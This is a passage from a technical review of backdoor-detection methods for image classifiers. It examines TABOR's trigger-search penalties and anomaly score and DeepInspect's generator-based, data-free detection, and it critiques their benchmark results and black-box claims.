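### What the wrong answers look like

The Neural Cleanse search returns a trigger for every label, even labels nobody has attacked. Guo and colleagues trained two traffic-sign classifiers, one clean and one backdoored, and ran the search on both to find out whether the incorrect triggers have anything in common.

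Some of the recovered triggers were far too large, and these usually did not overlap the planted trigger. Some consisted of pixels scattered across the image. Others had a plausible size and shape but hid the traffic sign the network was supposed to classify. Even when the search found the planted trigger, it sometimes returned a larger patch that covered it.

Guo and colleagues dismiss a patch that covers the sign because they assume an attacker will put the trigger in a corner. They reason that people would notice a sticker over the number on a speed-limit sign. The preprint therefore considers only geometric shapes and common symbols placed in the corners of a picture. This is a reasonable guess about a careful attacker, but the BadNets method also allows a trigger in the middle.

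### Four penalties

TABOR describes a trigger with the same mask M and pattern Δ as Neural Cleanse. ABS does too, and Tao (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, lists both among the methods built on it. For a label y, the preprint's version of TABOR minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f(x(1 − M) + ΔM)) + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄

where the sum runs over the clean pictures x. The first part is the classification loss from Neural Cleanse, and each of the four penalties addresses one of the faults.

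The penalty on size is

R₁ = λ₁·E(M) + λ₂·E((1 − M)Δ)

where E is the elastic net, the L1 norm plus the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). The first term makes large masks expensive, much as in Neural Cleanse. The second applies to the colours outside the mask. These have no effect on the stamped picture, because stamping multiplies the pattern by the mask, so without a penalty the search has no reason to change whatever colours it started with. The penalty pushes them towards zero.

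The penalty on scattered pixels is

R₂ = λ₃·s(M) + λ₄·s((1 − M)Δ)

where s adds up the squared differences between each pixel and its horizontal and vertical neighbours. A solid 4×4 patch in the middle of the picture has 16 edges where a 1 meets a 0, so s is 16. In a corner, two of its sides lie against the border and s is only 8. Sixteen separate pixels have four such edges each, which makes 64. All three masks have an L1 norm of 16, so Neural Cleanse would rate them equally.

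To penalise triggers that hide the main object, TABOR blacks out the trigger's region and checks whether the network still recognises the picture:

R₃ = λ₅·ℓ(y′, f(x(1 − M)))

Here y′ is the picture's true label. Removing a patch from the corner of a road-sign picture should make little difference to the network's prediction. But if the mask covers the number on the sign, the network will probably misclassify the picture, which raises the penalty.

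The last penalty deals with patches that are larger than the planted trigger. It shows the network the trigger alone, on a blank background, and requires the target label:

R₄ = λ₆·ℓ(y, f(MΔ))

This idea comes from methods for explaining a network's answers, which look for the smallest part of a picture that still produces the same answer. In a backdoored model, that part of a stamped picture should be the trigger. Guo and colleagues start with a separate explanation mask, M₁, which they multiply by the stamped picture, and then set M₁ equal to M. This gives

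(x(1 − M) + ΔM)·M = x(1 − M)M + ΔM²

If every value in M is 0 or 1, the first term on the right disappears and M² equals M, leaving only MΔ. But during the search, the mask also takes values between 0 and 1. At M = 0.5, a quarter of the original picture's brightness would remain, so R₄ approximates the explanation method.

R₄ also checks only that the trigger is sufficient. A patch with twice as many pixels as it needs can pass as easily as one with no surplus, so R₁ has to penalise the extra pixels.

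Dark triggers could cause a further problem, because R₃ and R₄ both fill the missing area with zeros. Suppose the planted trigger is a black square and the program stores black as zero. Cutting out the correct region then leaves a black square in the same place, so the network still gives the target label and R₃ penalises the correct mask. For R₄, the trigger alone would be an entirely black picture. Guo and colleagues used black squares in half of their backdoored ImageNet models, but a program that shifts the colours so that zero means grey would avoid the problem.

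### Setting the weights

The penalties have six weights, λ₁ to λ₆, which TABOR adjusts during the search. It starts with small weights, so the penalties have little effect, and finds a trigger. It then stamps the trigger on clean pictures and measures how often the network gives the target label. If this success rate reaches a chosen threshold, TABOR multiplies all six weights by a fixed factor. Otherwise, it divides them by that factor. It repeats the cycle until the penalties stop changing.

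All six weights rise and fall together, so their ratios never change. In the preprint's main settings, λ₅, the weight on R₃, starts at 10⁻⁶, and λ₆, the weight on R₄, starts at 10⁻². R₃ and R₄ are both classification losses, so the penalty on hiding the object is weighted one ten-thousandth as heavily as the penalty on insufficient triggers. R₃ therefore seems unlikely to have much influence on the search.

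Guo and colleagues picked the starting weights by hand, and the weight on mask size was a thousand times higher for ImageNet than for traffic signs. To see how much the choice matters, they took one traffic-sign model whose trigger was an 8×8 white square and ran all 64 combinations of two starting values per weight, a hundredfold apart. The recovered triggers barely changed, which suggests that small errors in the settings matter little, at least for an easy trigger in a single model.

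The preprint also assumes that the user sees only the model's output probabilities, not its weights. But its search uses gradient descent, which normally requires running calculations backwards through the network, so a user of an online service would need some way to estimate the gradients.

### A score with five terms

After the search, TABOR has one trigger for each label. It applies the same MAD outlier test as Neural Cleanse, but to the following score instead of the mask size:

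A = log(size) + log(roughness) − log(a₁) − log(a₂) − log(a₃)

Size is the share of the picture that the trigger covers. Roughness is the measure s from R₂, applied to the trigger's outline and divided by d(d − 1) for a picture d pixels wide. The other three terms are success rates:

- a₁ is the share of stamped pictures that the network assigns to the target label.
- a₂ is the share that it classifies correctly once the trigger's region has gone.
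- a₃ is its accuracy when it sees only the important part of the stamped picture.

A low score is suspicious. Because the terms are logarithms, halving a success rate changes the score by as much as doubling the trigger's size. A solid 4×4 patch in the corner of a 32×32 picture, with all three rates at 100%, scores log(16/1024) + log(8/992), or about −9.0 using natural logarithms. If the patch worked on only half the pictures, the score would be −8.3. Sixteen scattered pixels that worked every time would score −6.9, so the score can separate triggers that cover the same number of pixels.

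The score, like the penalties, handles black pixels poorly. It counts a pixel only if the mask times the pattern is above zero, so a perfectly recovered black square would have a size of zero, whose logarithm is undefined.

### What the peer-reviewed version changed

Guo, Wang and colleagues dropped three of the four penalties in the version they presented at the data-mining conference ICDM in November 2020, *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The search keeps only R₁, the penalty on size. They justify the elastic net by saying that it produces sparser masks than the L1 norm alone when pictures are large. But the added L2 norm can have the opposite effect. A solid mask of 16 pixels has a penalty of 16 + 4 = 20. A faint mask with 160 pixels at 0.1 has the same L1 norm but an L2 norm of only 1.3, so its penalty is 17.3.

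The explanation idea has moved into a separate pruning step. Once the search has finished, TABOR keeps the recovered trigger fixed, stamps it on the pictures and looks for a second mask M̂ that minimises

ℓ(y, f((x(1 − M) + ΔM)·M̂)) + λ·E(M̂)

TABOR erases as much of the stamped picture as possible while the network still gives the target label. The final trigger is M̂Δ. This handles oversized patches better than R₄ does, because E(M̂) directly rewards removing pixels that the trigger doesn't need.

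The new score has only two terms:

A = log((|M| − |M̂|)/d²) − log(a₁)

The first measures how much of the trigger pruning removed, and the second measures how often the trigger works. Guo and colleagues expect pruning to remove little of a planted trigger and the trigger to work on nearly every picture, which gives a low score. Natural triggers should lose more to pruning and work less often.

In the ideal case, the search recovers the planted trigger so exactly that pruning removes nothing, but then |M| − |M̂| is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Pruning may also keep important pixels outside the trigger. If M̂ is then larger than M, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. A working program needs a rule for both cases, and the paper doesn't give one.

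Small masks tend to get lower, more suspicious scores because the score depends on the number of pixels removed, not the share, although Guo and colleagues say that it makes no assumption about the trigger's size. A mask that shrinks from 16 pixels to 8 scores lower than one that shrinks from 500 to 450, even though the first has lost half its area and the second only a tenth.

The paper gives no reason for dropping the smoothness penalty, and other researchers still use the idea. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports on a European Space Agency competition to recover triggers from models that forecast a signal over time. One entry included a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring time steps, the one-dimensional equivalent of R₂.

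### The test on five datasets

Guo and colleagues ran the main test on five datasets: MNIST digits, GTSRB traffic signs, ImageNet photographs and two collections of faces (LFW and YouTube Face). On each, they trained one clean model and 20 backdoored ones. They used the BadNets method to plant a single backdoor in each backdoored model, with triggers that differed in size, shape and position. The preprint lists the triggers for traffic signs and ImageNet: squares in two of the corners and the Firefox logo in the other two, in five sizes each. The triggers covered 3.5% to 19% of a traffic-sign picture and 0.8% to 20% of an ImageNet photograph.

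The TABOR paper compares three detectors: Neural Cleanse, the Neural Cleanse search combined with TABOR's new score, and the full TABOR method. Each result gets one of four grades. A result is fully correct if the detector names only the target label of a backdoored model, or passes a clean model. It is partly correct if the detector names the target label and at least one other label. The third grade is for detecting that a model is backdoored but naming only the wrong label. The lowest is for missing a backdoor or reporting one in a clean model.

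Each cell in the table gives the number of backdoored models with each grade, in the order fully correct / extra labels / wrong label / missed.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with TABOR's score | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 0 / 0 / 4 | 19 / 0 / 0 / 1 | 20 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| GTSRB | 1 / 4 / 1 / 14 | 11 / 0 / 0 / 9 | 15 / 5 / 0 / 0 |
| ImageNet | 2 / 0 / 0 / 18 | 15 / 0 / 0 / 5 | 16 / 4 / 0 / 0 |
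| LFW | 16 / 0 / 0 / 4 | 19 / 0 / 0 / 1 | 20 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| YouTube Face | 3 / 12 / 2 / 3 | 17 / 1 / 0 / 2 | 18 / 2 / 0 / 0 |
| Total | 38 / 16 / 3 / 43 | 81 / 1 / 0 / 18 | 89 / 11 / 0 / 0 |

Most of the improvement in fully correct verdicts came from the score, which raised the number from 38 to 81. TABOR's own search added only eight more. The score requires a pruned mask, so the middle column presumably also includes the pruning step.

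The search looks more important if the goal is just to find the backdoor. Neural Cleanse named the true target label, alone or with others, in 54 models, Neural Cleanse with the new score in 82, and TABOR in all 100. The new search therefore found the last 18 backdoors, but the number of models with extra labels rose from one to 11. Guo and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, because missing a backdoor is worse than repairing a label unnecessarily. Someone deciding whether a supplier cheated might be less happy with several flagged labels when only one is a real target.

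TABOR raised no false alarms on the five clean models, and neither did Neural Cleanse with the new score, but five models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The ICDM paper reports that Neural Cleanse without that score raised false alarms on the clean traffic-sign and ImageNet models, while the preprint reports one only on the traffic-sign model.

Neural Cleanse did surprisingly badly on traffic signs. In the preprint, it missed all five white squares in the bottom right corner, from 6×6 to 14×14 pixels. Wang, Yao and colleagues, who designed Neural Cleanse, had detected white squares of up to 14×14 pixels in their own traffic-sign model, and Guo and colleagues say they used the same network design. Differences in training or settings might explain the conflicting results, but Guo and colleagues don't discuss the conflict in either version of the TABOR paper. The comparison may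 make Neural Cleanse look weaker than it is.

### How closely the triggers matched

A detector can name the right label and still recover the wrong trigger, so Guo and colleagues also measured fidelity. If M is the recovered mask and Mₜ the planted one, then

precision = |M·Mₜ| / |M|

recall = |M·Mₜ| / |Mₜ|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the recovered mask that lies on the planted trigger, and recall is the share of the planted trigger that the recovered mask covers. If the planted trigger is an 8×8 square and the search returns 40 pixels, 32 of them inside the square, then precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. F1 compares only the masks, so a patch in the right place but with the wrong colours can still have an F1 of 1.

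The table gives the average F1 and the planted trigger's success rate after the researchers tried to repair the models. Before the repair, the triggers succeeded at least 96% of the time on every dataset.

| Dataset | F1, Neural Cleanse | F1, TABOR | Success after repair, Neural Cleanse | With TABOR's score | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.584 | 0.680 | 30.3% | 18.7% | 11.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.447 | 0.638 | 75.5% | 45.8% | 1.5% |
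| ImageNet | 0.110 | 0.424 | 89.6% | 39.2% | 5.8% |
| LFW | 0.186 | 0.259 | 47.5% | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| YouTube Face | 0.172 | 0.272 | 36.0% | 23.0% | 4.8% |

TABOR's triggers overlapped the planted ones more closely on every dataset, though the match was still poor on faces. In the preprint's results for individual models, the trigger's shape made a large difference. On traffic signs, TABOR's F1 averaged 0.77 for squares and 0.50 for Firefox logos. On ImageNet the averages were 0.64 and 0.21. For one small logo, F1 was only 0.018, so the recovered mask hardly overlapped the planted one. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which includes TABOR in a benchmark, reports that Guo and colleagues had difficulty with larger and more complex triggers. Their figures support this for complexity, but fidelity did not fall steadily with size, and on ImageNet it was highest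 for the middle size, 60×60 pixels.

These figures also cast doubt on one of the faults TABOR was meant to correct. Dividing recall by precision gives the size of the recovered mask relative to the planted trigger. In the traffic-sign models, the Neural Cleanse mask was larger than the planted trigger in only six of 20 cases, all with triggers of 10×10 pixels or smaller. In the ImageNet models where the ratio can be calculated, the mask was always less than a fifth of the trigger's size. Pruning cannot correct a mask that is too small, because it only removes pixels.

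The fidelity figures for traffic signs and ImageNet almost certainly come from the older version of TABOR, which had four penalties and no pruning, so they don't show how well pruning works. For both detectors, the ICDM averages match the averages of the preprint's individual results to within rounding, even though TABOR's method had changed in between. The ICDM averages also carry over an error from the preprint. For one ImageNet model, the preprint gives Neural Cleanse an F1 of 0.616, but its precision of 0.598 and recall of 0.033 give about 0.06. The ICDM average of 0.110 can be reproduced only with the wrong value; the correct one would give 0.08.

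### Repairing the models

Guo and colleagues repaired the models with the same kind of retraining as Wang, Yao and colleagues, using the triggers each detector had recovered. After the repair with TABOR's triggers, the planted trigger succeeded between 1.5% and 11.2% of the time, and the networks classified 91% to 95% of stamped pictures correctly. Guo and colleagues say that accuracy on ordinary pictures also held up, but they define the accuracy in their table as accuracy on stamped pictures.

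Guo and colleagues attribute TABOR's improvement to both better detection and better triggers, but on traffic signs, detection seems to explain nearly all of it. Neural Cleanse failed to identify the target label in 15 of the 20 models. If the backdoor in those 15 kept its original success rate of 99.9%, they account for 74.9 percentage points of the 75.5% average. The success rate in the other five must then have fallen to about 2%, close to TABOR's result, even though Neural Cleanse's triggers were less faithful.

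The ImageNet results give more support to the claim about fidelity. With the new score, Neural Cleanse missed five models, which would account for 25 percentage points of its 39.2% average. The 15 models it detected would then have averaged about 19% after the repair, compared with 5.8% for all 20 under TABOR. A trigger that matches more closely probably does help on ImageNet.

### Several backdoors and other attacks

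Guo and colleagues also planted two backdoors in the same model. When the backdoors had different target labels, TABOR found both without flagging any other labels. When they shared a target label, TABOR and Neural Cleanse each recovered only one trigger, because the search returns a single trigger per label. In the preprint, Guo and colleagues repaired the first backdoor and searched again. TABOR found the second trigger in the traffic-sign model but not in the ImageNet model.

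TABOR also detected the backdoors in the two TrojanNN face recognisers on which Wang, Yao and colleagues had tested Neural Cleanse. The triggers it recovered, like those from Neural Cleanse, matched the planted ones poorly. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the more complex colours that TrojanNN produces. Apart from this test, they consider only triggers with regular shapes and leave others, such as watermarks, to later work.

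TABOR acknowledges that an attacker who knows about the method could plant a trigger that violates its assumptions. It argues that a very large trigger, or one that covers the main object, is easier for a person or a second model to notice in the images. A user who still worries about such triggers can combine the Neural Cleanse search with TABOR's score. That combination identified the right label in 82 of the 100 models, but this is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who deliberately picks a trigger that the penalties discourage.

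### Do the penalties help?

The test on five datasets separates the effect of the score from that of the search, but doesn't show how much each penalty contributes. That would take an ablation, which removes one of the four penalties at a time and measures what changes. Guo and colleagues left this to future work, and no later study appears to have done it.

The closest substitute is *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023), which compared Neural Cleanse and TABOR while testing its own detector. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues ran both in TrojanZoo, a shared collection of backdoor attacks and defences, on models with square triggers in varying positions and random colours. They describe both detectors as judging a model by the size of its recovered triggers, so they probably didn't use TABOR's own score. In that case, the comparison shows the effect of TABOR's altered search alone.

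| Data and network | Backdoored models | Flagged by Neural Cleanse | Flagged by TABOR | Clean models | False alarms, Neural Cleanse | False alarms, TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100 | 93 | 92 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| GTSRB | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 45 | 44 | 40 | – | – | – |

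In total, Neural Cleanse flagged 294 of the 305 backdoored models and TABOR flagged 291. Each gave three false alarms on 130 clean models. TABOR's altered search made almost no difference to detection and took longer, averaging 2,129 seconds with a 20×20 trigger on ImageNet, compared with 1,154 for Neural Cleanse. This roughly agrees with Guo and colleagues, who found TABOR two to three times slower. However, most of the triggers in these tests were tiny, at 2×2 or 3×3 pixels on the smaller pictures. Neural Cleanse already handles such triggers well, so the penalties could improve on it only slightly.

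Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *MM-BD*, with more mixed results. They trained 30 CIFAR-10 models for each of ten attacks and gave both detectors ten clean pictures per class. A detection counted only if the detector identified the right target label. The table shows results for the attacks that used pictures from every class except the target.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | TABOR |
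|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 96.7% | 73.3% |
| Single-colour patch | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Faint chessboard over the whole picture | 100% | 93.3% |
| One slightly altered pixel | 36.7% | 93.3% |
| Noisy patch blended into the picture | 33.3% | 86.7% |

Wang, Xiang and colleagues blame TABOR's weaker results on its extra constraints on shape and colour. This doesn't explain the whole pattern, since TABOR was far better at finding a single altered pixel or a blended patch, and did worse on the solid patches Guo and colleagues designed it to find. When the attacker put single-colour patches on pictures from only one class, TABOR's detection rate was 26.7%, compared with 90% for Neural Cleanse. TABOR was also faster than Neural Cleanse here, taking 58 seconds per model rather than 308, so its running time depends heavily on the implementation.

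## DeepInspect: a generator that proposes a trigger for every label

ABS and TABOR both start from clean pictures, and TABOR repeats its search for every label. DeepInspect is meant for users who have no clean pictures and may have thousands of labels to check. Chen and colleagues assume that the user knows only the size of the input pictures, the number of labels and the confidence scores that the model returns for any picture. They also assume that the attacker can poison as much of the training data as necessary, in any way.

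DeepInspect first uses the model to produce substitute pictures. It then trains a second network, the generator, to propose a trigger for each label, and checks whether any label's trigger is unusually small. If so, the user can retrain the model on generated triggers to disable the backdoor.

The reasoning is similar to that of Neural Cleanse. Chen and colleagues picture each class as a cloud of points. Poisoning adds points near the ordinary ones but gives them the target label, which creates a short route to that label from every other class. The distance to a label is the largest change needed to move any other class there. These distances should be similar across labels in a clean model, but in a backdoored model the distance to the target label should be much smaller than the rest.

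### Reconstructing pictures from the model

Model inversion works backwards from a label to an input. Privacy researchers developed it as an attack on face recognisers: with only the trained model and one person's label, they could produce a recognisable picture of that person. DeepInspect uses the same idea to replace the missing data. For a label t, it looks for a picture x that minimises

c(x) = 1 − f(x; t) + AuxInfo(x)

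where f(x; t) is the probability that the model assigns to t. AuxInfo is an optional term for anything else the user knows about the pictures. If the model gives a picture a probability of 0.2 for "stop sign", the first part of the cost is 0.8, and gradient descent changes the pixels to bring it down. In their speed tests, Chen and colleagues recovered five pictures per label. That makes 50 pictures for the ten MNIST digits and 13,110 for a face recogniser with 2,622 labels.

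The substitute pictures must cover every label. If the model already assigns most of them to one label, a search for that label returns a tiny trigger, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor, because most of the pictures don't need to change (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*).

Inversion also partly defeats the purpose of doing without clean data, because training data often contain personal information and inversion reconstructs them. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* raises this problem for collaborative learning, in which several parties train a shared model without showing each other their data. *CLIP-Inspector* uses a different substitute for clean data. It recovers triggers with about 1,000 unlabelled pictures from outside the model's task, which are much easier to obtain than training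 data.

### Training the generator

DeepInspect adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN). An ordinary GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces fake pictures and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. In DeepInspect, the inspected model replaces the discriminator and its weights stay fixed, so only the generator learns.

The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and a label t, and produces a trigger Δ = G(z, t). Because the label is an input, one generator can produce triggers for every label. During training, the program picks a label at random, adds the trigger to a substitute picture x and checks how the inspected model D classifies the result. Different values of z can give different triggers for the same label, whereas Neural Cleanse finds a single trigger per search.

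Three losses guide the training. The target-label loss is

L_trigger = average of −log D_t(x + G(z, t))

where D_t is the probability of label t. It is about 0.1 when the model gives the target label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. The adversarial loss is

L_GAN = average of (D_prob(x + G(z, t)) − 1)²

and is supposed to make the altered picture indistinguishable from the original. Finally, a hinge loss limits the trigger's size:

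L_pert = average of max(0, |G(z, t)| − threshold)

Here |G(z, t)| is the L1 norm, the total change that the trigger makes to the picture. A trigger below the threshold costs nothing, and one above it pays for the excess. The total loss is

L = L_trigger + γ₁·L_GAN + γ₂·L_pert

with the weights γ₁ and γ₂ chosen so that the triggers succeed at least 95% of the time.

The adversarial loss is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues don't define D_prob. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator outputs the probability that a picture is real, but an image classifier has no such output. If D_prob means the probability of the target label, this loss pushes the generator in the same direction as the target-label loss and doesn't help make the pictures look real.

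DeepInspect adds the trigger to the picture's pixel values, while Neural Cleanse, ABS and TABOR replace the pixels under a mask. Addition can reproduce a white square, because adding a large enough value turns any pixel white if the program caps values at the maximum. It can't exactly reproduce a grey square, because the same addition would have to brighten dark pixels and darken bright ones. The generator may still find some other small change that activates a grey trigger's backdoor. The BadNets models in the DeepInspect tests all had white squares.

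A colour picture of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a generator that produces all of them needs many layers and a lot of computation, and its training is unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore train an auto-encoder on the substitute pictures. One part of the auto-encoder compresses a picture into a short code, and the other part, the decoder, turns the code back into a picture. They place the decoder between the generator and the inspected model, so the generator only has to produce a short code. DeepInspect can then propose only triggers that the decoder can draw, and the decoder has learned from reconstructed pictures.

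### Testing only the small triggers

After generating a trigger for every label, DeepInspect looks for a label whose trigger is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse does this with the ordinary MAD test, which measures the spread of all the sizes together. The double MAD test measures the spread separately on each side of the median, and DeepInspect uses a variant of it that ignores the upper side.

The ten mask sizes from the Neural Cleanse example show the difference. Suppose the smallest is 45 instead of 12, so the sizes are 45, 60, 62, 65, 66, 70, 80, 95, 110 and 140. The median is still 68 and the scaled MAD is still 14.8. The smallest size is 23 below the median, so its anomaly index is 23 / 14.8 = 1.55 and the model passes the ordinary test.

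DeepInspect's one-sided test uses only the five sizes below the median. Their distances from it are 23, 8, 6, 3 and 2, with a median of 6. Multiplying that 6 by 1.4826 gives 8.9, and 23 / 8.9 = 2.59. Chen and colleagues call this ratio the deviation factor. It is above their cut-off of 2, so the test flags the label. The test has caught a backdoor that the ordinary test missed if an attacker did plant one with that target label, but the flag is a false alarm if the model is clean.

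The results differ because the large sizes are spread out and the small ones are close together. The sizes of 95, 110 and 140 make the ordinary test less likely to flag small sizes, although they are irrelevant to whether 45 is suspicious. If the other nine sizes stay the same, the ordinary test flags the smallest size when it is 38 or less, and the one-sided test flags it when it is 50 or less.

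A one-sided test isn't always stricter, though. In an example from Real Statistics' online guide *Double MAD*, the ordinary test flags two low values and two high ones, while the double test flags only the high ones. The one-sided test also estimates the normal spread from fewer values. On a ten-label model it uses five, one of which may belong to the target label.

Chen and colleagues apply the test to each trigger's hinge loss, the amount by which its size exceeds a threshold, rather than to the size itself. Subtracting the same threshold from every size doesn't change the deviation factor, but the hinge loss is zero for any trigger smaller than the threshold. With a threshold of 55, the smallest size in the example would become 0 and the median 13. The deviation factor would then be 13 / 8.9 = 1.46, and the model would pass. The choice of threshold can therefore change the verdict, and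 the paper doesn't report the values used.

### Five backdoored models

Chen and colleagues tested DeepInspect on five backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They inserted the backdoors with BadNets on MNIST and the German traffic signs (GTSRB), and with TrojanNN on the larger networks. The table also shows the results of repairing the models.

| Model | Labels | Trigger | Deviation factor | Accuracy | Trigger's success | Deviation factor after repair | Accuracy after repair | Trigger's success after repair |
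|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 4×4 pixels | 3.59 | 98.8% | 100.0% | 1.56 | 99.1% | 7.4% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 4×4 pixels | 3.15 | 96.1% | 98.9% | 1.42 | 97.1% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 40×40 pixels | 3.82 | 85.9% (top five) | 98.3% | 1.67 | 86.6% (top five) | 9.4% |
| Faces, Trojan Square | 2,622 | 7% of the picture | 6.91 | 70.8% | 99.9% | 1.79 | 70.1% | 9.7% |
| Faces, Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 7% of the picture | 6.68 | 71.4% | 97.4% | 1.82 | 70.9% | 8.9% |

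All five backdoored models had a deviation factor above 2 and all the clean ones stayed below it, so DeepInspect made no errors. Most interestingly, it did this without clean pictures. But ten models are too few to establish an error rate, and the deviation factors are averages over ten runs, so a model with an average of 3.15 could have fallen below 2 in some runs. Four of the five backdoored models also closely resemble ones that Neural Cleanse had already detected with clean pictures.

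### Larger triggers and several target labels

To test the effect of trigger size, Chen and colleagues backdoored traffic-sign models with white squares of various sizes. DeepInspect detected all of them. Neural Cleanse missed the 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 squares, and its anomaly index tended to fall as the squares grew.

DeepInspect's advantage here may partly reflect the data, because Chen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the same reconstructed pictures as DeepInspect. They argued that this made the comparison fair. It is fair for a user who has no clean data, but it is weak evidence of how well Neural Cleanse works when used as its designers intended. Neural Cleanse looks for small masks, so a tiny trigger should be the easiest kind for it to find. Its failure to find the 2×2 square therefore suggests that the reconstructed pictures were at least part of the problem. When Dong and colleagues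 later trained 43 traffic-sign models with 2×2 triggers and gave Neural Cleanse 12,630 clean pictures, it found the target label in all 43, with help from an added rule that also flags any mask smaller than a quarter of the median size. The evidence on large squares is less clear, because earlier tests of Neural Cleanse with clean traffic-sign pictures gave conflicting results.

Chen and colleagues also compared the two detectors when both had clean data and found their performance "comparable", though they give no figures. They call DeepInspect "provably more reliable" than Neural Cleanse, but the paper contains no proof, and the clean-data test suggests that DeepInspect loses its advantage in detection when the user has real pictures. Its generator does seem to work better with poor substitutes for real pictures.

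The researchers next planted backdoors with several target labels in MNIST models. They gave each stamped training picture a label drawn at random from a set of three, five or seven, and counted the attack as successful if the model answered with any label in the set. DeepInspect detected the backdoors with three and five targets but missed the one with seven. Neural Cleanse, again run on inverted pictures, missed all three.

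Such backdoors are hard to find for two reasons. First, the planted trigger no longer leads reliably to any one label, so a search for a trigger that produces a single label has to add something to it. Second, when seven of the ten labels are targets, most triggers are small, so the median belongs to a target label and no small trigger stands out. Five targets should also be hard to detect. If their triggers are similarly small, all five are about equally far below the median, and the double MAD formula gives each a deviation factor of only about 0.7. Either one of the five must have had a much smaller trigger than the others, or the program must have computed the spread differently. Chen and colleagues propose changing the target-label loss so that the generator can target several labels at once.

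Chen and colleagues leave two other kinds of attack to future versions. An attacker who knows the method could choose classes so that the change needed to reach the target label isn't noticeably small, though this would probably lower the trigger's success rate. In clean-label attacks, the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. The paper suggests detecting these attacks by measuring the change needed for every pair of source and target classes. There are 1,806 pairs for the 43 traffic signs but almost 6.9 million for the 2,622 faces, and measuring that many would use up much of the time that a shared generator saves.

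### When one generator saves time

Training a generator takes a long time even when there are few labels, so DeepInspect is faster than Neural Cleanse only when there are many. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster on the ten digits and 1.2 times faster on the 43 traffic signs, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster on the 1,000-label model and 9.7 times faster on the 2,622 faces. The auto-encoder contributed to DeepInspect's speed. Neural Cleanse can't use one because it searches for the mask and the colours separately.

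Both totals include the time for model inversion. A user with clean pictures could skip that step with either detector, which would increase DeepInspect's lead on the large models. But Chen and colleagues don't say whether they used Neural Cleanse's early-stopping shortcut, which had made Neural Cleanse about four times faster on the YouTube Face model. A similar saving would remove most of DeepInspect's lead on 1,000 labels.

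*An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that shares two authors with DeepInspect, lists as a drawback that DeepInspect's running time "increases significantly for large models". This is consistent with the earlier result, because sharing a generator avoids a separate search for each label, but every training step still has to run the inspected model.

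### Repair without clean data

To repair a model, DeepInspect uses the generator to produce many triggers for the suspected target label. It adds them to 15% of the substitute pictures, leaves the pictures' labels unchanged, and retrains the model for ten passes on these and the unaltered substitutes. It uses another 10% of the substitutes to choose the training settings.

Before the repair, the planted triggers worked at least 97.4% of the time. Afterward, they worked between 7.4% and 9.7% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by no more than one percentage point. That is a good result for a repair that uses no real data. With clean pictures to use in the repair, Chen and colleagues could reduce the trigger's success to about 3%.

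The substitute pictures may explain part of the gap. Inversion searches for a picture that the model assigns to the target label with high confidence, and in a backdoored model, a pattern resembling the trigger is an easy way to get that result. Retraining on such a picture with the target label would reinforce the backdoor. Chen and colleagues don't report checking for this.

All five repaired models passed DeepInspect's own test, with deviation factors between 1.42 and 1.82, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they are safe to deploy. This conclusion is too generous, because the planted trigger still worked on 9.4% of the pictures in the 1,000-label model, where a random guess would hit the target label 0.1% of the time. A model can therefore have a deviation factor below 2 and still contain a backdoor that an attacker could sometimes use.

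### Is DeepInspect really black-box?

A black-box detector can only submit pictures to a model and read its outputs, while a white-box detector also has the model's weights. Chen and colleagues call DeepInspect the first black-box method of its kind and say it could work as a third-party service that recovers triggers using only the model's public interface.

The training procedure they describe does need such information. To improve the generator, gradient descent has to work out how the loss changes with each of the generator's weights. Each weight affects the loss through the pixels of the altered picture, so the calculation multiplies two quantities and adds up the products over all the pixels:

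(change in loss per pixel) × (change in pixel per generator weight)

The user owns the generator, so they can calculate the second quantity. The first depends on the inspected model, and calculating it usually means working backwards through the model's layers, which requires the weights. Model inversion by gradient descent also requires them.

A user could instead estimate the first quantity by raising and lowering each pixel value slightly and seeing how the confidence scores change. Each training step would then take two queries per value for each picture, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit and 301,056 for a colour picture of 224×224 pixels. Some estimation methods need fewer queries, but Chen and colleagues don't describe one or report a number of queries.

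Dong and colleagues also conclude that "black-box" in DeepInspect means having no clean data, and that the method still requires white-box access to the model's gradients. They list TABOR among the methods that need gradients too, although Guo and colleagues made a similar black-box claim in their preprint.

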